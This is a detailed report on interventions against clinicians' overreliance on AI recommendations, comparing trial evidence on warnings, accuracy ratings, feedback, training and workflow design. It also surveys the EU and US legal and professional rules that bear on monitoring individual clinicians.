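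The first experiment also included a group who were told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which gives the same information as the error rate but sounds more favorable. This group made errors on 20% of the misleading samples. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers state the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant.

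Vicente and Matute's case for a lasting benefit is also weaker than it looks. After the AI was turned off in the third experiment, warned participants misclassified 15% of the samples on which it had misled them, compared with 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for those who had never had AI. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning worked because only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI. But the direct test of the warning is the comparison between the warned and unwarned groups, which did not differ significantly.

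Most participants could already tell that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, people who had received no information about its accuracy estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they had followed its wrong advice more than any other group. A reminder that only tells clinicians AI can be wrong is probably telling them something they already know, when they need to know which of today's recommendations to doubt.

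In this task, the warnings did not make people reject more correct advice. But the task was so easy that people in earlier experiments got at most 6% of the samples wrong on their own. Anyone who doubted correct advice could confirm it by looking at the picture. A radiologist with a blurred scan often can't do that, so warnings could make clinicians reject more correct advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

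Warnings have failed in other settings too. Vered and colleagues told participants about an AI's limitations and said they could contradict it, but participants still followed its wrong recommendations. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, clinicians reading chest X-rays also followed incorrect advice after being told the system was unreliable.

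### Warnings about a particular case

A more specific warning worked better with physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained to use AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each one. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

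One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group that saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

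This is the most direct evidence that a message at the point of use helps physicians who receive wrong AI advice. The interval is wide, so the benefit could be anything from trivial to large, and the trial does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the light for each case. It also tested errors that people had written into the advice. Another language model may spot such errors easily, but several models trained on similar text may all make the same natural mistake. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and the physician could overtrust both the advice and the light.

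The result gives little support to reminder notices for flagged clinicians. Every physician in the treatment group received the ratings, so no one had to identify who overtrusts AI, and the ratings pointed to the doubtful cases. A notice about a clinician's past acceptance rate requires flagging that clinician first, and it can't show which cases are doubtful.

### Feedback on past performance

A reminder notice that describes a clinician's own pattern is a form of audit and feedback, in which an organisation measures professional practice, compares it with a standard and reports the result to the professional. Audit and feedback is among the most heavily tested ways to change clinical practice. The latest review from Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers 292 randomised studies. In the pooled results, feedback raised the share of care that met the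 standard by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

The median improvement was 2.7 points, but results varied widely. A quarter of the measured outcomes improved by 8.6 points or more, and another quarter did not improve or got worse. Most groups that received feedback also received other interventions, including education (56%) and reminders (15%).

Older reviews reported larger typical effects. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* gives a median improvement of 7%, based on 47 studies, for the 2003 Cochrane review. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* gives 4.3% for a later review with 140 trials. The decline may not mean that feedback has become less effective, because each review covered a different set of studies and the newer studies may have started from better care.

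The effect of feedback appears to depend on how an organisation gives it. According to a summary by the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute (OHRI), the latest review advises organisations to give people their own figures instead of a team's, choose a measure with substantial room for improvement, involve respected colleagues and compare people with the best performers. The review of 140 trials found larger effects when feedback came from a supervisor or colleague, was repeated, was given both in writing and in person, and included a target and a plan of action.

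A notice about overtrust could follow much of this advice. A senior colleague could show the family doctor her record of 400 unedited drafts, and the two could agree that the doctor will open the patient's notes before sending any draft that mentions a drug. The colleague would find it much harder to set a target without knowing how many of the drafts were wrong. The doctor would also have little room to improve if she is one of the many vigilant clinicians whom the rule flags by mistake.

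A poor target can distort care. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a US quality measure that requires hospitals to complete several steps of sepsis treatment within strict time limits. Missing one step can make the case count as a failure. Critics say that the measure draws attention from the patient to the paperwork and may encourage unnecessary antibiotics. In a study of three hospitals by Rhee and colleagues, reviewers agreed on the starting time for these limits in only 36% of cases. A target for overrides would be easier to meet than the sepsis measure without improving care, since a doctor could reword a few sound drafts.

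### Letters to high prescribers

Most feedback trials include everyone in a practice or hospital. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics in general practice* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) reports an English trial that is closer to a flagging programme because it contacted only outliers. The trial included 1,581 family practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top fifth for their area. England's chief medical officer wrote to half of them, saying that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics. Over the next six months, the practices that received the letter prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotics than those that did not.

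The letter cost very little, and a 3.3% reduction across hundreds of practices is worthwhile. But an effect of that size would barely help correct one clinician who no longer checks AI output.

Frequent feedback can have a larger effect. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested monthly emails that told US clinicians whether they were among the "top performers" at avoiding needless antibiotics for coughs and colds. Over 18 months, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 19.9% to 3.7% among clinicians who received the emails and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. Because the rate also fell in the control group, a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the emails, which the researchers estimated as a reduction of 5.2 percentage points.

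The same trial tested a software change that asked clinicians to type a reason for the antibiotic, which colleagues could then read in the patient's record. This reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 points. A year after the trial ended, inappropriate prescribing had risen again in both groups, with a larger rise among the clinicians who no longer had to type a reason. Both measures would probably need to continue for as long as the hospital wants the effect.

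The researchers in these trials also knew that an antibiotic does not help an ordinary cold, so a lower prescribing rate was better for patients. A programme against overtrust lacks this advantage, because a lower rate of accepting AI recommendations is better only if the ones clinicians reject are wrong.

### How repeated notices lose force

The emails in the antibiotic trial kept working for 18 months, but they were accurate and arrived only once a month. Notices that interrupt people at work are less effective. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders in their records software. With each additional reminder during the same patient's visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer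 when more of the reminders were repeats.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that high false-positive rates also erode clinicians' trust in automated alerts and make clinicians less responsive to them. They suggest setting alert thresholds carefully, giving alerts different levels of urgency, and using software that withholds them at bad moments, such as during resuscitation.

In the earlier example of a deployer that checks every batch of 100 cases, a vigilant clinician would receive about three undeserved notices over 12 batches. She knows she reads the AI output carefully, so each notice gives her a reason to ignore the next one. If she later stops reading carefully, she may ignore a notice that might have helped.

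Even a reminder that works would prevent few errors. Suppose a clinician catches 30% of the AI's errors and a reminder raises that rate by 6.2 percentage points, the average effect of feedback in the Cochrane review. In 1,000 cases with a 2% AI error rate, she would see 20 errors and catch about one more than before. If the reminder also made her reject an extra 1% of the correct recommendations, she would reject about 10 more of those. Some of these rejections would do no harm, because she might choose an equally good treatment, but a deployer that counted only the extra error caught would miss most of the reminder's effect.

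### Physicians who had taken an AI course

The trial of AI-trained physicians mentioned earlier began in June 2025 in Pakistan. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out its plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

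The researchers randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups of 22. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. One group received the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participant's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

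| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the cases with wrong advice. The physicians did not have to use the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

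Wrong advice still misled physicians in the trial after 20 hours of training. The trial does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, which would mean the training prevented much of the loss, or they might have lost the same 14 points as the trained physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* also criticizes the trial for lacking an untrained comparison group.

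Answering that question would take a trial that randomly assigns physicians to take the course before or after the test, with everyone receiving a mix of correct and wrong advice during the test. The trial should report results separately for correct and wrong advice, so that a course that only taught distrust would not look like a success.

The trial can be roughly compared with the traffic-light trial, which some of the same researchers ran with a similar design. Physicians gained 7.6 points from the ratings, a little over half of the 14 points that physicians in the earlier trial lost because of wrong advice. The trials involved different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, so the comparison only indicates scale.

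A course about bias alone may achieve little. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that attempts to train biases away have had inconsistent results. A junior doctor who cannot tell that a mammogram has been misread would probably gain more from extra practice with mammograms than from a module on automation bias.

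### Practice with a system that fails

Training can also let people experience wrong advice instead of only telling them about it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of software that diagnosed faults. All of them learned that the software could be wrong, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, though still not everything they needed to.

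This supports training with examples of failure, though students in a short laboratory session may behave differently from clinicians who have used a good system for a year. But Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on became less inclined to follow it, and warn that a bad first impression could make users too reluctant to use it.

Medical schools have started to combine the two approaches. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then worked with a chatbot in a web application built for the pilot. The paper notes that little research has examined automation bias in students at this stage.

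### Phishing tests at a health system

The largest test of a programme resembling the proposed sequence took place in health care but concerned phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or other information. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months and studied two kinds of training.

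The first was an annual online course that every employee had to take. It lasted 35 to 40 minutes, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. The second, embedded training, resembles a reliance drill. The organisation sends a fake phishing email, and an employee who falls for it immediately receives training material.

Neither the annual course nor the embedded training had much effect. According to UC San Diego, employees who had recently completed the course were about as likely to fall for the emails as those who had taken it longer ago. Because the course was compulsory, this comparison does not show how employees with no training would have behaved. The results for the embedded training are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. Expert Insights reports that it reduced failures by 1.7%.

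SC Media UK's *Research* reports that 56% of employees clicked on at least one malicious link, more than a quarter failed at least twice, and nearly 10% failed three times or more. One person fell for all ten emails. Click rates did not improve over time.

Some employees do seem to have been consistently more likely to click than others. As a rough check, if every employee had received ten emails and had the same chance of clicking on each one, about 18% would have clicked at least twice and about 4% at least three times. The actual shares were clearly higher. Part of the difference could come from people's jobs, since a receptionist who opens messages from strangers all day has more reason to click than a surgeon. Even so, a programme that retrained only people who clicked three or more times would have left out more than four-fifths of those who clicked at least once.

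Phishing is an imperfect comparison. Clinicians may take a lesson about their own patients more seriously than one about computer security, and a deployer could design better training than a short module. But the phishing lesson is simpler, because clicking on a fraudulent link is always wrong. Accepting an AI recommendation is usually right, so retraining has to teach clinicians to tell good advice from bad. The phishing result is still a strong reason not to assume that a mandatory course works just because everyone has completed it.

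Mandatory training also takes a lot of staff time. A 40-minute course for 19,500 people takes 13,000 hours a year. Giving the 20-hour course from the Pakistani trial to everyone in the hospital group with 500 clinicians would take 10,000 hours. Retraining only the 160 clinicians flagged in one round would take 3,200 hours, and 2,200 of those would go to vigilant clinicians.

### Recording an opinion before seeing the AI

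Workflow changes apply to everyone, so the deployer does not need to identify who overtrusts AI. The best-known approach is cognitive forcing, which means designing the software so that people have to think before accepting its advice.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of showing an AI's suggestions to 199 online participants, who chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to click to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the people a hospital is most worried about.

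A later test with professionals found a more serious drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Writing down an answer may make people defend it. If so, recording a first opinion replaces some over-reliance with under-reliance, and whether patients benefit depends on how often the AI is better than the clinician.

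*Augmentation or erosion?* nevertheless describes an ideal user of diagnostic AI who forms her own hypotheses first, treats the AI output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. It presents this as a framework that nobody has tested as a whole. The veterinary result suggests that investigating disagreements needs as much attention as forming hypotheses first. For example, a hospital could ask for a second reader when the clinician's recorded opinion and the AI output conflict, instead of leaving the clinician to choose between them.

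The time needed to record first opinions depends on the work. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day and takes 15 seconds to record a first opinion on each would spend 25 minutes a day on this step. If the AI is wrong on 2% of scans, that time would mainly protect her from two wrong outputs. A hospital could reduce the time by asking for first opinions only on difficult or dangerous cases.

### Explanations and uncertainty

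Explanations are a popular alternative because they add no compulsory step. They are meant to help a clinician notice when the AI's reason for a conclusion is poor, but a persuasive explanation can increase her trust without making her any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Vicente and Matute cite a systematic review in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

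Showing uncertainty is more promising because it helps clinicians decide which recommendations to check. The best evidence is the traffic-light trial, in which a red light marked a recommendation as doubtful. This approach only works if the ratings are accurate, because a high confidence rating on wrong advice would steer clinicians away from the cases that most need checking. Confidence information can also raise acceptance overall, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief.

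### Workload and the organisation of the work

No trial appears to have tested whether giving clinicians less work or more time reduces overtrust in AI. A lighter workload might not help, because extra information and interruptions had no significant effect in the electronic prescribing experiment with medical students.

Strong evidence shows that hospitals can reorganise a whole task around AI without harming patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In interim results, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

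The trial also counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include cancers that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI failed to mark them, the rate should have been higher with AI support. MASAI did not measure overtrust directly, and some radiologists may have deferred to the AI too much, but any such effect did not stop the programme from finding more cancers with much less reading.

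The researchers measured what happened to patients under two ways of organising the work, rather than how often each radiologist agreed with the AI. This avoids most of the difficulties with acceptance rates. The study required more than 100,000 women and several years, so a hospital could not repeat it for every new tool.

Weaker evidence from sepsis care supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, a system in which a rapid response nurse reviews the AI's alerts and decides whether to escalate them. Patients received antibiotics sooner after it was introduced. Another programme, in five emergency departments, combined automated monitoring with nurses who followed up each alert and specialists who advised by video. The share of patients whose care met the US sepsis measure rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. Neither result comes from a randomised trial, and faster treatment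 does not show that the nurses caught the false alerts. But a nurse assigned to review alerts has time to check them that a doctor in the middle of a consultation often lacks.

### The evidence compared

| Measure | Best evidence | Effect | Duration | How direct for clinical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning before use | Vicente and Matute | Errors on misleading samples 17% instead of 30%, but 32% instead of 35% when repeated | One session of about 14 minutes | Low: lay participants and an invented disease |
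| Accuracy rating for each case | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | Reasoning score 7.6 points higher | One session | High: physicians with wrong AI advice, but written cases |
| Feedback on past performance | Latest Cochrane review | 6.2 points more care that meets the standard; median 2.7 | Varies by trial | Low: other clinical behaviour |
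| Letter to outliers | Hallsworth and colleagues | 3.3% fewer antibiotics | Six months | Low: other behaviour, but only outliers received it |
| Monthly comparison with peers | Meeker and colleagues | 5.2 points less inappropriate prescribing | 18 months, with some loss a year later | Low: other clinical behaviour |
| Course on AI | *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Unknown; wrong advice still cost trained physicians 14 points | One session after the course | High for the remaining bias, none for the benefit of training |
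| Practice with failures | Bahner and colleagues | More checking, but still incomplete | Laboratory sessions | Low: students and a simulated spacecraft |
| Test followed by immediate training | Ho and colleagues | 1.7% reduction in phishing failures | Eight months | Low: health care staff, but not AI advice |
| First opinion before the AI output | Fogliato and colleagues | Less agreement with both right and wrong advice | Reading sessions | Moderate: veterinary radiologists |
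| Lighter workload | No trial on overtrust | Unknown | Unknown | None |

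## What laws and professional rules require and allow

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor US federal law requires deployers such as hospitals to count how often each clinician accepts AI advice. Both rely on clinicians to review the advice properly, but neither gives hospitals a method for checking whether clinicians do.

### Which medical AI is high-risk in Europe

Most of the AI Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. Most medical AI enters this class through the rules on medical devices. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before it goes on sale. Most software for diagnosis or decision support needs this assessment, but manufacturers may certify some low-risk devices themselves.

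The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage and the evaluation of workers. A tool that only drafts messages or notes may not qualify by either route if its vendor does not intend it for a medical purpose. The high-risk duties might therefore not apply at all to the system used by the family doctor who sent 400 AI drafts unchanged.

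Those duties have not yet taken effect because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates, and the later one applies to medical devices.

| What the AI system does | Usual reason it is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Marks possible tumours on scans | Medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
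| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | Use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Evaluates clinicians' performance at work | Use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Drafts messages or notes, with no medical purpose | Usually not high-risk | No date |

Some hospitals will have longer to comply. The rules will cover a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that buys scan-reading software in 2027 might never come under these duties for that software if it is never significantly redesigned. The delay may still be welcome, since *The EU AI Act* cites a study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

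The rules for devices could also change again before 2028. The European Parliament's public health committee wants to remove requirements that duplicate those in medical device law, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

### The Act's rules on automation bias

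Article 14(4)(b) explicitly mentions automation bias. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, to interpret that output correctly, and to override it.

This duty falls on the developer, which the Act calls the provider, and it concerns awareness rather than behaviour. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, knowing that the AI made mistakes did not stop people from following it, so a clear warning in the manual may not prevent overtrust, even if a developer could argue that it satisfies the duty. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness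 requirement is likely to be difficult to enforce.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, in this case the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor how the system operates, following the developer's instructions, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. None of this requires tracking individual clinicians. The monitoring duty covers the AI system, and a log that meets the Act's requirements might not record what the clinician decided.

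The developer's instructions could still create a duty to track clinicians. Article 14 allows the developer to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions. If those instructions required hospitals to review each user's acceptance rate every quarter, a hospital that ignored them would risk breaking the law. A vendor that sells monitoring software would have a commercial reason to write such an instruction.

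The competence requirement may also matter once a hospital has evidence about a particular person. If viewing times show that a radiologist has signed hundreds of AI-supported reports without opening the images, and the hospital does nothing, it could hardly claim to have assigned oversight to someone competent. The hospital must also give her "necessary support", and retraining her will not meet that requirement if she has only 20 seconds per scan.

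The Act also has a rule on staff AI literacy, which the Omnibus weakened. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that developers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, where previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. A hospital can meet this duty with a general course, without proving that each clinician learned to catch errors or retraining those who miss them.

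Effective oversight may need more than the legal minimum. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework in which some people oversee the work that others do with AI. In their example of scans for brain bleeds, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance, and the hospital sets aside time for both. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

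### When the flagging software is high-risk

Software that flags clinicians for overtrust may itself be a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, as well as AI used for decisions on promotion, dismissal or other terms of work.

Examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page suggest which systems count as high-risk. A law firm's system that scores lawyers' working habits and uses the scores to allocate cases is high-risk, but a system that measures progress in voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee is not. A program that privately shows a clinician her own pattern of accepting AI advice would resemble the training example in giving feedback only to her, though it would draw on her real work. A program that reports her to a manager who can order retraining would be much closer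 to the law firm example.

Annex III systems can sometimes avoid being classed as high-risk if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. Faegre Drinker, a law firm summarising draft guidelines from the Commission, says this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's work performance, reliability or behaviour, so flagging clinicians for overtrust would probably count.

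A simple count, however, may not be AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. A database query that lists everyone with a 100% acceptance rate only applies a rule a person wrote. A model that learns how long each scan should take and flags clinicians who read too fast is probably AI. The model is the better measure, but using it could bring more legal duties than using a simple count.

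Article 25 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes a deployer take over the developer's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Some of those obligations would be unfamiliar to a hospital, which could take them on by accident if it bought software to track an AI system's accuracy and then used the software to rank radiologists.

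Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how most Annex III systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must cover who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and how anyone affected can complain. Article 27 does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, although the paper *The EU AI Act* presents these assessments as mandatory for high-risk clinical AI. A public hospital might therefore have to assess software that flags radiologists for overtrusting AI, but not the AI that reads their scans.

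### Data protection and consultation with staff

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even when the flagging software is only a spreadsheet, because a log that identifies a clinician is personal data. The hospital needs a legal basis for using the log, and consent is a weak one at work because an employee may not feel free to refuse. A hospital would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in patient safety or, if it is public, on its public task. It would then have to show that the monitoring is necessary and that less intrusive methods would not work. The poor accuracy of acceptance flags makes this harder.

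The hospital must tell clinicians what it records and why. If it collected logs to check the AI, using them later to judge staff may be incompatible with that purpose. Systematic monitoring of employees will often require a data protection impact assessment. Clinicians can also ask for a copy of their own data.

The AI Act requires hospitals to keep the logs for at least six months, but judging whether one clinician overtrusts the AI can require far more cases than she handles in that time. Data protection law allows a hospital to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, so the hospital would have to justify keeping the logs longer.

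The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Automatically locking a radiologist out of a system she needs for her job could fall under this restriction. A manager's review would avoid it only if the manager considered the case instead of approving every flag without looking.

Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. National law can go further. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which represent employees, a say in decisions to introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. German courts read this broadly, so the rule can apply even if a hospital installs the software for a purpose other than monitoring. Separate laws give staff representatives in public hospitals similar rights.

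The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR for employees. Some states require notice of electronic monitoring, and unionised hospitals may have to bargain over monitoring that could lead to discipline. For most American clinicians, the main protections come from their hospital's own rules on reviewing their work.

### American rules on independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also exempts some decision-support software from US device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the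 software meets the other conditions for the exemption.

Under the FDA's guidance, a tool can be exempt because it allows doctors to review the reasons for its advice, even if no doctor ever does. The guidance is for developers and does not require hospitals to check whether doctors review those reasons.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends formal governance of AI tools, continued monitoring of their quality, confidential reporting of safety events and training suited to each role. It does not call for scoring individual clinicians.

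Professional rules hold clinicians responsible for the final decision. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be able to give her reasons. Accepting every recommendation does not in itself breach this standard, but a doctor who cannot explain why she accepted any of them might be in breach.

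Some states require independent review by law, particularly for insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Since July 2026, an Arizona law has required a medical director to review such denials personally and exercise independent medical judgment. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates.

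Under laws like these, an insurer's review times could be evidence against it. If its doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per denial, as Cigna's reportedly did with PxDx, it would be very hard to argue that they had considered each patient's history. A state regulator would have good reason to request those records and to reject a reminder to the doctors as a remedy.

### Using existing professional review

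US hospitals already have a procedure they could use when a clinician is flagged for possible overtrust in AI. The Joint Commission's standards have long required them to review the performance of doctors and others with clinical privileges (permission to provide particular kinds of care). In ongoing professional practice evaluation, departments regularly look at measures such as complication rates. If something causes concern, the hospital can begin a focused professional practice evaluation, a closer look at one person's work over a limited period.

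A hospital could add a measure of AI use to the routine review and decide in advance what result would start a focused one. A colleague in the same specialty would then examine the clinician's cases, talk to her or watch her work. This could lead to no action, extra training, temporary supervision or, in a serious case, a restriction of privileges. This would be fairer than an automatic order to retrain, because someone would first look for other explanations for the result.

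Reading a random sample of her cases would not achieve much, though. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 55% chance that 30 cases would include no wrong recommendation, so the reviewer would often have no error to ask about. At five minutes a case, it would also take 400 hours to review 30 cases for each of the 160 clinicians flagged in the earlier example. The reviewer would learn more from cases where the AI is already known to have been wrong, from viewing times, or from watching the clinician work through a simulated session.

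The procedure is also limited to people with hospital privileges, so most nurses who respond to sepsis alerts would fall under ordinary personnel rules instead. A family doctor in an independent practice or a doctor who works for an insurer may have no such review.

A formal response can have lasting consequences. If a professional review restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days, the hospital must report her to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record that future employers consult. An order to take a course would not normally have to be reported, but a ban on using an AI system might be if the doctor could not do her usual work without it. Resigning while under investigation can also lead to a report.

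### Blame for disagreeing with the AI

A 2026 mock-juror study with 282 participants suggests that how a clinician reviews a scan affects whether people blame her. About 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the scan had received one review, compared with 53% when it had received two. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so their verdicts could differ.

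The result gives clinicians a legal reason to take a second look and to keep proof that they did. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI output would provide that proof, but it carries a risk because, if a radiologist changed a correct first opinion to match wrong advice, the record would show exactly when she made the error.

A clinician also has reason to fear overriding the AI. If she dismisses a possible bleed that it marked and the patient dies, a lawyer can show the jury that she ignored a correct warning. If she instead accepts a wrong result, she can at least say that an approved system reached the same conclusion. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with about 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When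 it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

This gives doctors an incentive to accept advice even when they have doubts. It may also explain why stored AI results were more misleading in the lung cancer pilot. A programme that flags clinicians for accepting too much creates the opposite incentive. A clinician would then face a reminder for agreeing with the AI too often and a lawsuit for a single wrong override. A hospital could ease this conflict by making it easy to record the reason for an override and by promising not to discipline anyone for a reasonable override, though it cannot guarantee how a court will rule.

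### Flag records in court

Every US state protects some records of peer review, the process in which clinicians assess a colleague's work, so that reviewers can speak frankly. The details vary, but the protection usually covers documents that a review committee creates or requests for its own use, and does not normally cover records kept for other reasons. A patient's lawyer may therefore be able to obtain a log showing that a doctor opened an AI result for only two seconds. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeal court ordered a hospital to hand over the audit trail of a patient's electronic record.

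The flag itself is less certain to be confidential. If a peer-review committee ordered the analysis and kept the result, the hospital would have a good argument for keeping it confidential. The argument is weaker if software sent the reminder automatically, or if managers also used the figures to measure productivity. It is weaker still for data that a vendor reviews with its clients, as Pieces Technologies says it does, because the vendor may have no connection to the committee. A hospital that wants protection would have to set up the programme under its peer-review rules before collecting the data.

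Even then, the state peer-review privilege has gaps. Federal courts have generally refused to apply it to claims under federal law. A doctor who believed her hospital had flagged her because of her race could sue for discrimination and ask to see how it treated colleagues with similar acceptance rates. Florida's constitution gives patients access to many records of harmful medical incidents, including some that peer-review law would otherwise protect. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects information a hospital assembles for and reports to a patient safety organisation, but not the patient's medical record or data the hospital keeps separately for other purposes.

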